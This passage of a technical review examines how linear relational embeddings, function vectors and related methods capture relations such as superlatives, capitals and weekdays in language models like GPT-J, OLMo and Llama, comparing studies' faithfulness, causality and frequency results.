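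As an upper bound, they replaced the whole state s with s′. In two other comparisons, they put the answer in the subject's position, either as the final state o′ or as the output vector of the answer's first token. If the LRE edit merely wrote "easiest" over "lucky", it should behave like these two answer substitutions. For the relations they plotted layer by layer, the edit's effect rose and fell with that of replacing the whole state, so it is close to the effect of actually changing the subject.

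Even the full swap stops working in the deeper layers, once attention has copied information about "lucky" to later positions. Low causality in a deep layer is therefore weak evidence against the LRE.

### Why edits succeed more often than predictions

Causality in GPT-J averages 0.81 across the relations, compared with 0.59 for faithfulness. The individual relations below use one prompt wording each.

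| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjective and superlative | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Country and capital | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Person and occupation | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Average of all relations | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The two scores have a correlation of 0.84 across relations, which Hernandez and colleagues take as a sign that LREs with causal influence are also faithful. Part of this agreement comes from tuning, because they chose β to make the two scores agree as well as possible. With β = 1, the correlation is only 0.58. They also chose the layer and rank for each relation to maximise causality. Maximising faithfulness instead lowered the correlation to 0.74.

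Causality is higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, partly because the choice of layer favours it and partly because it is an easier test. To be faithful, the LRE has to find the right token in the whole vocabulary from s alone. For an edit, the experimenter supplies the target, o′, by running the model on another subject. An error in b also cancels in the subtraction. The model's own non-linear layers then process the edited state, so it only has to be close enough to s′ for them to produce the new answer.

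An LRE could thus predict occupations badly and still give the direction from one person's hidden state towards another's. High causality with low faithfulness suggests that W contains directions the model uses to tell subjects apart, but that the mapping from subject to object is not linear. Hernandez and colleagues similarly conclude that a linear approximation can be good enough for editing without capturing the whole computation.

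The score of 0.97 for superlatives also doesn't test the original observation that easy-to-easiest runs parallel to lucky-to-luckiest. The edit replaces one superlative, "luckiest", with another, "easiest". If the model adds a constant superlative vector to every adjective, that vector is in both o and o′ and cancels out of their difference. The edit could work just as well if the model does something else.

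### One direction for each object

In the edit above, the target o′ belongs to one particular subject. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, instead look for a direction that all subjects with the same object share, such as "located in France". They compute an LRE from 20 examples, invert it at low rank and apply the inverse to the states of an object:

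v = mean of W†(o − b)

Here W† is the low-rank inverse, and they rescale v to length 1. To change Paris's country from France to Germany, they subtract the direction for France from the hidden state at "Paris" and add the one for Germany, scaling both to a small fraction of the state's length (7.5% in Llama-2-7B). They do this at every layer so that later positions can't copy the original fact from an unedited layer.

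They compared these directions with two alternatives, the weights of a linear support vector machine and the average hidden state of the subjects with a given object. They used each set to classify new subjects and to edit them.

| Source of the directions | Classification, Llama-2-7B | Edits, Llama-2-7B | Classification, GPT-J | Edits, GPT-J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverted LRE | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
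| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Average hidden state | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

The averages classify almost as well as the support vector machine but are much worse for editing. This illustrates the difference between information that can be read from a hidden state and information the model uses. The same difference appears across layers in Llama-2-7B, where directions from earlier layers were better for editing and directions from later layers, up to layer 19, were better for classification.

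The edit scores aren't comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues, because Chanin and colleagues count an edit as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. An edit from "France" to "Germany" would pass even if it left "Germany" at 2%, "France" at 1% and some other word at 50%. The same rule applies to all three methods, so the ranking within the table is not affected.

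Oddly, edits worked 31% of the time when the LRE was computed from a single example about the same object, such as a French city for "located in France", but 70% of the time when the example was about another country. Chanin and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that other objects have a regularising effect.

The method needs several subjects per object because it must be tested on a subject that was not in training. Chanin and colleagues therefore excluded one-to-one relations such as countries and capitals. The results provide almost no evidence about superlatives, because two adjectives rarely share one.

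### A vector from a feed-forward layer

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) changed the relation instead of the subject. They worked mainly with GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, and studied its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and add their output to the hidden state at that position.

To find where the model retrieves a capital, they gave it one example, France and Paris, and asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they passed the hidden state at the last position through the output layer to see which token ranked highest. "Poland" ranked highest for several layers, then "Warsaw" abruptly replaced it at layer 19. The feed-forward part of that layer caused this change, so they saved the vector it had added.

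They then tried the vector on nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the obvious next word is "China" and nothing hints at capitals. When they replaced the outputs of feed-forward layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model predicted "Beijing". They compared this with the unaltered model's prediction on the same text. They also saved similar vectors for capitalising words and forming the past tense, each from a single prompt.

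The average effect was clear but often too small to change the answer. Capital cities rose from about 10th place to 3rd, and became the top token in 21.3% of cases. Past tenses rose from about 7th to 3rd for regular verbs and from 6th to 3rd for irregular ones, but reached the top in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 53.5% for capitalised words. The most common failure was no real effect, seen in 37% of countries, 19% of verbs and 4% of words to capitalise. Sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia.

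One vector can turn China into Beijing and Poland into Warsaw if it raises the scores of all capitals and the hidden state already favours the right one. If the vector v reached the output layer unchanged, it would add v·g(y) to the score of each token y, whatever the country. Suppose the state for "China" gives China a score of 6, Beijing 4 and Warsaw 1, and v adds 3 to every capital. Beijing then has the highest score, 7, ahead of China with 6 and Warsaw with 4. Normalisation and the remaining attention layers complicate the real calculation, but this explanation fits the earlier finding that static offsets from countries to capitals mainly distinguish the two classes.

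A superlative vector could work in the same way, provided that the state for "lucky" already makes "luckiest" more likely than "easiest". Merullo and colleagues did not test superlatives, and the most similar tasks they tested gave mixed results. In those tasks, they looked for a pattern in which the subject first becomes the top prediction and the answer then replaces it. They found it for pairs like "able" and "unable" but mostly not for plurals, even though the mapping from "album" to "albums" is as close to one-to-one as the mapping from a country to its capital.

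The pattern was absent for the three relations that are not one-to-one, including people and their nationalities. GPT2-Medium still answered 73% of the nationality questions correctly, so it must find nationalities another way. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is specific to one-to-one relations, but their evidence is the missing pattern, which is less direct than a failed attempt to transfer a vector would be.

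Replacing a single feed-forward layer raised the right answer's rank but not to first place, so the model may build up the change over several layers. The capitalising vector did worse when the tokenizer split the answer, as it splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". On the larger GPT-J, capitalising worked well, but the effects were weaker for past tenses and capital cities. Merullo and colleagues had chosen the layers by hand for GPT2-Medium and suggest that different layers might work better for GPT-J.

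In the most informative control, removing the top third of GPT2-Medium's feed-forward layers cut accuracy from 41% to 4.5% on a task that requires capitalised answers. Adding the saved capitalising vector in their place raised accuracy to 29.5%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to zero. The model could do without many of these layers when the task only required copying a lowercase word from the prompt. So for capital letters, one constant vector does a large part of what the missing layers did, and its sign matters, as expected of an offset.

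### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) took their vectors from attention heads (GPT-J has 448). Each prompt contained ten example pairs, such as words and their opposites, followed by a new word.

To find the heads that transmit the task, Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed which relation to apply. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer increased. In GPT-J they kept the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task.

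They added this vector to the hidden state at the last position, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only words the model gets right when it sees ten correct examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
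| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

As a control, they averaged the whole hidden state over the example prompts and added that instead. On prompts without examples, this gave GPT-J an accuracy of only 9.5%, so the selected heads contribute something that the average state doesn't isolate. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector for opposites added, GPT-J completed five sentence frames with the opposite of a given word in 46% to 68% of cases, compared with at most 2.7% without it.

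In a separate test on GPT-J without examples, the vector for capitals reached 83.2%, the one for plurals 47.0% and the one for past tenses 19.7%. LREs did slightly better on past tenses than on capitals, so a relation that fits one kind of linear description may not fit another. The tasks did not include superlatives.

### Is a function vector an offset?

Todd and colleagues argue that the vector for opposites does more than add a constant offset to the output, because opposites are symmetric and a constant offset can't represent a symmetric relation. This is true even if the offset only has to rank the right word first, rather than match its vector exactly. Adding a constant to the final state changes the log-odds of "small" over "big" by the same amount in every prompt, but opposites require an increase when the word is "big" and a decrease when it is "small", unless the prompt already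 favours the opposite over the word itself. Since the vector does work, later layers must be doing something that depends on the word.

They also tried to rebuild each vector from the words it promotes. They passed the vector through the output layer and searched for another vector that gives nearly the same probabilities to all tokens. The rebuilt vector scored 39.6% for opposites, compared with 48.2% for the original, and 29.0% for capitals, compared with 83.2%. So raising the right class of words explains some of the effect, but leaves much of it unexplained for capitals.

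Todd and colleagues' remaining argument is that function vectors have almost no effect when added in late layers, whereas a vector that acted directly on the output should work in any layer. They conclude that the middle layers process the vector non-linearly. The late failure alone doesn't show this, because a linear step that converts middle-layer vectors into the output format would also make a middle-layer vector useless if added after the conversion. The case of opposites is stronger evidence, because any purely linear processing would still turn a constant vector into a constant addition at the end.

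Merullo and colleagues' vectors act in later layers and look much more like word offsets. Both kinds of vector could exist in one model, with attention heads passing on which relation to apply and later feed-forward layers making the change. Neither study tests whether they are steps of the same process.

### Retests on newer models

*Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, 2024) reports that some hidden states at the last position of a prompt express only the relation, and that transplanting them into another prompt changes which fact the model recalls.

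Later attempts to repeat such results have had mixed success. *Steering off Course* (2025) retested function vectors and task vectors across many models. Task vectors are whole hidden states taken from example prompts. The study compared the accuracy of both methods with each model's accuracy after seeing five examples. Even with the best layer chosen for each combination of model and task, task vectors passed the lowest threshold for this comparison in 69% of combinations and the highest in 16%. It also found that the number of attention heads that suits GPT-J may not suit other models.

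The results seem to depend on the model family. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reproduced its main function-vector results on Qwen3, but could not get the vectors to make Gemma 3 perform a task without examples. On the older Gemma-2, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports perfect scores for past tenses, plurals and capital cities. In Mistral, the vector for past tenses also scores perfectly, but capital cities score 0.48 and capitalising words 0.06. Past tenses were among the weakest tasks in GPT-J, so the ranking of relations differs between models.

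It is also unclear whether a model has one vector per relation. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared vectors taken from example pairs with vectors taken from written instructions, in models including Llama-3.1-8B. It found no common representation, though it notes that this can't prove there is none. If the same is true of superlatives, "easy, easiest; lucky" and "Give the superlative of lucky" could lead to "luckiest" through different vectors.

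According to *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), word2vec-style arithmetic works on hidden states only in a subspace that isolates meaning, because hidden states also contain much else, such as spelling and capitalization. For surface tasks such as finding a word's first letter, the study reports much higher accuracy with a subspace based on certain attention heads than with raw hidden states. A superlative involves both meaning and spelling, so it isn't obvious which subspace would suit it.

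### What the model would have done anyway

A successful intervention shows that a linear change is sufficient to alter the output, but the model may still compute the relation in another way. For example, a model could store each superlative in a separate entry, with no rule connecting them. Replacing the state for "lucky" with the one for "easy" would still change the output from "luckiest" to "easiest", because the model would look up the other entry.

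The edits by Hernandez and colleagues are harder to explain in this way, because a W computed from eight adjectives also works for others, which suggests that the model treats adjectives alike. But the shared mechanism could be a general one for identifying which word the prompt is about. To test this, one could compute W from a prompt that only repeats the adjective and use it to edit a superlative prompt. If this also turned "luckiest" into "easiest" 97% of the time, the original score would be weak evidence about superlatives in particular.

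Merullo and colleagues took each vector from a single prompt, so it is unclear whether the model adds that same vector across inputs when nobody intervenes. The feed-forward layers might normally add different vectors for Poland and China, with the saved one close enough to work for both. Comparing these layers' outputs across many countries would help to decide this. For superlatives, the comparison would cover many adjectives, including some whose superlatives are single tokens.

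## Comparisons across relations

An LRE reproduces 88% of GPT-J's answers about capitals but only 6% of its answers about company CEOs. Several groups have tried to explain such gaps by checking whether linearity correlates with other properties of the relations, such as how often their facts appear in the training text. But relations differ in many ways at once. A country and its capital probably appear together more often than a company and its CEO, the capital is more closely associated with its country, and there are far fewer capitals than possible names for a CEO. With fewer than 30 relations to compare, it is hard to tell which of these differences matters.

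### How often subject and object occur together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subject and object of a fact appear together in a model's training text. They studied GPT-J and two OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters. The OLMo developers publish the training text and its order during training, so the group could search about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and count every training sequence that contained both the subject and object of a fact. For GPT-J they counted documents instead of sequences, which gives almost the same result where both methods are possible.

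They then computed LREs for 24 factual relations from the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues. They dropped the landmark-to-continent relation because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. They preferred the causality score to faithfulness because early in training a model often predicts the same token for every subject, and an LRE can match that output without representing anything about the subjects.

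Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times the subject and object occurred together. Its correlation was 0.66 with the subject's frequency and 0.59 with the object's, so how often the two appear together seems to matter more than how often either one appears. Average causality exceeded 0.9 above about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but three models are too few to tell.

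The thresholds held throughout training. Merullo and colleagues tested the OLMo models at eight points between 41 billion and two trillion tokens, and relations that had passed the threshold by the first point very likely had a good LRE by then. This counts against the idea that linear structure appears late, once a model has become good at everything. Some rarer relations also had good LREs, so passing the threshold isn't a requirement.

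A model can also give correct answers about a relation without having a good linear map for it. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing five examples, but causality for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations occurred together about 21 times on average in the training data. The opposite also happened at one point during training, when the relation between foods and their countries had a causality of 65% but accuracy was still 42%.

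If frequency and linearity go together, one can also use a model to estimate how often names occurred in its training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to make these estimates from LRE scores and the model's own probabilities. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true count. For objects in relations the forest had not been trained on, about 70% of estimates for OLMo-7B were correct, roughly 30 percentage points more than without the LRE scores.

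The forest trained on OLMo got 65% of its estimates right on GPT-J, compared with 42% without LRE scores and 31% for always guessing the average. The advantage was much smaller when the forest was trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo (49%, compared with 41% for both alternatives). Estimates of how often two names occurred together were hardly better than guessing the average. Individual estimates can also be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

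None of this shows that repetition causes linearity, and Merullo and colleagues don't claim that it does. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models on texts that mention certain facts more or less often, which they considered too expensive.

It is also unclear how the result applies to superlatives, which they did not test. Across eight common-sense relations, the correlation in OLMo-7B was only 0.42, and they suspect that co-occurrence is a poor measure of a model's exposure to such relations. This seems even more likely for superlatives. Few texts state that "luckiest" is the superlative of "lucky", and a model can learn the connection from separate sentences that use the two words in similar ways. One could instead compare common and rare adjectives within the relation, since an account based on frequency predicts that the LRE will work better for "easy" than for "gaudy".

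### What the subject evokes

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a relation is linearly decodable if its objects are salient, meaning that the subject's hidden state evokes the correct object before any question is asked. On this account, "France" strongly evokes Paris, but a company's name hardly evokes its CEO.

To measure this, they adapted the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), a method for reading hidden states. The older logit lens passes a middle-layer state directly to the output layer, although the two may use different formats. As Rohweder and colleagues describe it, the Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by a Jacobian averaged over many texts and output positions. The result shows which words the state makes the model more likely to produce.

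Their own version, the entity lens, uses one neutral prompt, "{} is known for", and one type of entity at a time. To build the lens for countries, they insert several reference countries into the prompt, compute the Jacobian Jᵢ for each and average:

lens(s) = mean of Jᵢs

This is the matrix part of an LRE, computed with a question that doesn't name any relation. A contrastive version, mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ), subtracts what the subject has in common with the reference entities. For Russia, it should favour "vodka" over "Europe". But the subtraction can also remove the answer if the reference entities share it. For French speakers, "French" had a median rank of 47 among all tokens when the reference people were not French, and 665 when they all were. Without the subtraction, the ranks were 64 and 55 respectively.

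For each relation, they asked OLMo-3-7B the actual question and recorded its answer's rank in the lens. The median rank was about 7 for capitals, 17 for athletes' sports and 32,000 for CEOs. Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens had a rank correlation of 0.74 with LRE faithfulness, even though the lens used neither the relation's prompt nor its list of objects.

The overall correlation depends heavily on two of the 28 relations, which cover the years US presidents were born and elected. OLMo's tokenizer treats the space before a number as a separate token, so the LRE and the model both predicted a space, and faithfulness was a meaningless 100%. Moving the space into the prompt was clearly the right correction, and it raised the correlation from 0.42 to 0.74.

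The results also vary between models. The table shows the rank correlation with LRE faithfulness for both versions of the entity lens and for the logit lens.

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Plain entity lens | Logit lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
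| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The simpler logit lens did better than both entity lenses on Qwen3 8B and GPT-J, and about as well on Mistral. The entity lens is more consistent, since it never does as badly as the logit lens does on Pythia, but part of this consistency comes from adjusting the prompt. In four of the models, Rohweder and colleagues added a line break before the prompt because the hidden state at the first position can be abnormally large. In Qwen3 8B, this raised the correlation of the contrastive lens from 0.34 to 0.66.

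Other explanations did not account well for the OLMo result. The number of subjects per object, which ranges from 1 to 189, correlated only weakly with faithfulness (0.36), and controlling for it raised the lens correlation slightly, to 0.76. The lens correlation was also about 0.76 after controlling instead for the probability the model assigns to the answer tokens in general. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when all relations about people, or any other type of subject, were left out.

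The number of possible answers still matters when it is very small or very large. LREs are more faithful than the lens predicts for the gender of names and the continents of landmarks, which have few possible answers. They are less faithful than predicted for fathers, mothers and CEOs, where nearly every subject has a different answer.

Comparing facts within a relation reveals a more serious problem. If salience makes an answer linearly decodable, the LRE should do best on the subjects that evoke their answers most strongly. But the correlation between the two ranks within a relation was usually weak, with a median of 0.24 and a range from −0.40 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues attribute these low values to the dataset.

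### Shared first tokens and ambiguous names

An audit of the dataset that Hernandez and colleagues assembled, which most later studies reuse, found two main faults. The first is that scoring by first token cannot distinguish objects that begin with the same token. In 6 of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the distinct objects share their first token with another object. The figure is 61% for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities, many of whose names begin with "University".

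The second fault is that a name may not evoke the intended person or object. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token in the lens is the start of "whistleblower" or a similar word, apparently because a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen handles whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens shows "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star name "rho01 Cnc" evokes machine tools because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

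These faults weaken the comparisons between single facts, but they don't explain why LREs fail for fathers and mothers. Shared first tokens make a match easier, so without them the 7% for fathers would probably be lower. Ambiguous names are less of a problem for faithfulness than for the lens, because faithfulness compares the LRE with the model's own answer, whichever Barry Sobel that answer is about. The lens may do worse because its prompt contains no examples that suggest an actor.

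### Exchanging parts of two LREs

An LRE adds a constant, b, to a term that depends on the subject, βWs. To find out what each part contributes, Rohweder and colleagues took two relations with the same subjects and combined the constant of one with the subject term of the other. For one pair, a country's capital and its largest city, they tested 22 countries where the two cities differ.

Suppose the constant for "capital" raises the scores of all capitals, and the subject term for Australia raises the scores of all Australian cities.

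| | Canberra | Sydney | Ottawa | Toronto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant for "capital" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Subject term for Australia | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The sum of the subject term and the constant favours Canberra. If the LRE for largest cities has a similar subject term for Australia, swapping the constants, but not the subject terms, would change the answer from Canberra to Sydney.

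The results in OLMo-3-7B mostly fit this account. The table shows how many answers were correct when the constant was fixed and the subject term came from different sources.

| Relation | Subjects | Own term | Other relation's term | Entity lens | No subject term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
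| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for capitals still produced 12 capitals when used with the subject term for largest cities. So the constant mainly determines the relation, and the subject term mainly determines the country. But the subject term isn't fully interchangeable, since only 6 capitals were correct when it came from a question about currencies.

There are three reasons for caution. The LRE was right for only 12 of the 22 countries, although the model answered correctly for all of them. The relations in each pair are also closely related, and a harder test, with fathers and mothers, was impossible because the LREs for those relations almost never work. Finally, Rohweder and colleagues changed the approximation rather than the model's hidden states, and decoded the combined vector directly. The experiment therefore shows how an LRE splits up the computation,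 but not whether the transformer splits it up the same way.

It is unclear whether the relation also lies in the constant for superlatives. Xia and Kalita's success without b doesn't settle this, because W can supply a constant of its own. Swapping constants between comparatives and superlatives would be a good test, because they have the same subjects and GPT-J's LREs reproduce over 90% of its answers for both. One would first have to subtract the average adjective from the hidden states and use only single-token words. If adding the superlative constant to the comparative subject term then produced "easiest" rather than "easier", this would be good evidence for a shared superlative vector in the output.

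### Frequency and salience compared

Rohweder and colleagues also tested frequency as a predictor, on the same 28 relations and the same measure of faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
| --- | --- |
| Plain entity lens | 0.77 |
| Contrastive entity lens | 0.74 |
| Frequency of the object | 0.57 |
| Co-occurrence of subject and object | 0.46 |
| Frequency of the subject | 0.14 |

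Salience looks like the better predictor here. But the co-occurrence result of 0.46 doesn't directly contradict the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found, because they used the causality score, an ordinary correlation, older models and a different selection of relations. The larger selection includes relations such as the religion people associate with a first name, for which co-occurrence counts mean little.

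The two explanations may also describe different stages of one process. Texts that often mention France and Paris together could make Paris salient in the hidden state for France, which could make Paris easy to decode. In that case, the lens would predict faithfulness better simply because it measures a later stage. Rohweder and colleagues controlled for how likely the answer tokens are in general, but they don't report the lens correlation after controlling for co-occurrence. Their experiment with countries does suggest that frequency plays some part. The LRE found the capitals of 7 of the 9 countries from the original dataset but only 5 of the 13 they added, which are rarer in text.

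Both studies left out superlatives, and neither explanation covers them well. The entity lens might work for adjectives with another neutral prompt, but salience alone would not fully explain superlatives. An adjective's hidden state has to support its comparative, its opposite and its superlative, and no single ranking of associations can put all of them first. Something must select the superlative in the same way for nearly every adjective. The LRE also works for superlatives even though almost every adjective has a different one, whereas it fails for CEOs and parents, where the answers vary in the same way. Regular use in similar sentences could explain the difference, but nobody has tested this in the same way as the factual relations.

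### Invented answers about unknown entities

If one map serves a whole relation, it will return something for any subject, including one that doesn't exist. Lu and colleagues suspected that this makes language models hallucinate, or give a made-up answer instead of saying they don't know. A model would be more likely to refuse when the relation is non-linear, because it would have no single map that could easily produce a plausible object.

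The researchers tested this with 15 factual relations and 200 invented subjects for each. The questions included which constellation the star Bolo-03459 belongs to and who the CEO of Dalete Systems is. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found possible real namesakes for only 5 of the 3,000 questions. Four instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters answered the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer named something specific or was a refusal. Its labels matched human labels on all 200 answers the researchers checked.

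Models gave invented answers more often for more linear relations. The correlation between an affine map's fit on real subjects and the rate of invented answers was 0.58 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.60 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.66 in Gemma-7B and 0.84 in Mistral-7B. In two larger Mistral models, it was 0.90 with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 with 123 billion.

A second test used real subjects. Among answers that didn't match the dataset, those for more linear relations were more often of the right kind, such as a real country when the question asked for a country (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). But the test favours relations with short lists of possible answers, because a made-up person did not count as a plausible father, and it is much easier to make up a person than a country.

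The number of possible answers is also the main alternative explanation for the first test's result. A model that has never heard of a hall can guess "United States" with some chance of being right, whereas a guess at a CEO's name would almost certainly be wrong. Relations with few answers may also be easier to fit with an affine map. Lu and colleagues controlled for the answers in six ways, and linearity remained a significant predictor in five of them. The sixth controlled for the effective number of answers, which gives less weight to rare ones. This number and differences between the models together explained 61% of the variation in invented answers. Adding linearity raised this to 65%, and its contribution was no longer significant (p = 0.09).

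Another of their checks suggests the same thing. When they replaced the affine map with a constant offset, the correlations were almost as high, between 0.57 and 0.81. In static word vectors, offsets for facts mainly reflected the class of the answer. So a measure of how closely a relation's objects cluster might predict invented answers as well as linearity does.

The wording of the instructions also has a large effect on how often the models hallucinate. In the main test, they had to answer with a single short phrase, which discourages refusals. Without this instruction, Llama hallucinated in only 0.1% of cases, too few for a meaningful correlation, while the other three models still showed correlations between 0.66 and 0.80. When instructed to say "I don't know" if necessary, all four models almost stopped inventing answers. They could therefore usually refuse when asked to, even for linear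 relations, so it is less likely that a linear map prevents them from detecting gaps in their knowledge.

A relation can also have a low linearity score because it combines several relations that are each linear. For products and their makers, Lu and colleagues fitted separate maps for cars and for software, and both did better than the common map. But the gains were tiny (0.018 and 0.009 on a scale where the relation scores about 0.9), so such mixing explains little here.

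The study did not test the proposed mechanism directly. One could apply the map for constellations to the hidden state for Bolo-03459 and check whether it predicts "Scorpius", the model's answer. If the map predicted the invented answers no better than always guessing the most common constellation, the explanation would be much less plausible.

### Circles of weekdays and months

Relations could also fail to be linear because the model doesn't represent their subjects along straight lines. The best-studied example comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), who looked for features that need at least two dimensions in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The coordinates of a point on a circle qualify because each restricts the other however the axes are rotated, whereas latitude and longitude are two roughly independent numbers that can be represented separately.

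To find such features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as the sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and scored each group by how hard it was to split. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked in the top 28 of 1,000, and each formed a circle in the right order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

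Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

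In Mistral and Llama, they moved the hidden state for "Monday" to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the prediction towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire hidden state did. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. Unlike the correlations across relations, this is causal evidence that the models use these two dimensions to determine the day.

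The relation "next day" can still be linear. If the days are evenly spaced around a circle, a single rotation matrix takes each day to the next. Engels and colleagues call the day features non-linear only because they need more than one dimension, and still count them as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

The map does depend on the number of days. "Two days after" and "three days after" are two different rotations, so each is a linear relation. If the number is a second input, also represented as an angle, no single linear map of both inputs gives the answer. For angles a and b, the first coordinate of the answer is

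cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

and this requires multiplying the inputs with each other. The weekday questions are thus linear for any fixed number of days but not as a whole.

The interventions show that later layers use the circle to identify the day named in the prompt, but not how they get from that day to the answer, so it is unclear whether models rotate anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites Feucht and colleagues (2026) as evidence that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the computation. The title of the study by Feucht and colleagues attributes "base-10 addition" to Llama instead.

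Gupta and colleagues question whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, as if the circle also represented the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B too, but they were at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. The phrase "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

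When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer state around the circle at a constant speed, the later layers also responded unevenly, changing little near each weekday and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. The weekday names among the output tokens explain only part of this pattern, and a concept with just seven values may be a special case.

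The same unevenness supports the idea that one reason LREs need the correction factor β is that derivatives taken at the subjects miss steep changes between subjects.

An affine map only has to give the right output for the seven weekdays, so it doesn't matter whether the points between them mean anything. Circular features are therefore a problem for constant offsets but not for relational linearity in general, and they don't explain why LREs fail on CEOs.

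## Theory: where linear structure could come from

The training objective of a language model does not include offsets, so linear structure must be a by-product of training. Some explanations attribute it to regularities in text, because "easiest" differs from "easy" in the same way as "luckiest" differs from "lucky", and the vectors reflect this. Others attribute it to the way a network stores facts, and these explanations apply even if the facts follow no pattern.

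### Equal ratios in word counts

Skip-gram, the model behind Mikolov's best vectors, gives each word two vectors, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words (a context word). Their dot products are related to pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

Here p(w, c) is the probability of finding w and c close together, and p(c | w) is the probability that a word near w is c. PMI is zero if the two words meet as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often. Write v(w) for a word vector and u(c) for a context vector, and suppose that v(w)·u(c) equals the PMI. Then

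(v(easiest) − v(easy))·u(c) = log [p(c | easiest) / p(c | easy)]

because p(c) cancels. The offset therefore depends only on the factor by which each context word becomes more or less common. The table gives invented counts of four context words near 10,000 occurrences of each adjective.

| Context word | easy | easiest | Factor | lucky | luckiest | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
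| of | 200 | 800 | 4 | 100 | 400 | 4 |
| very | 400 | 40 | 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 0.1 |
| exam | 50 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| ticket | 10 | 10 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 1 |

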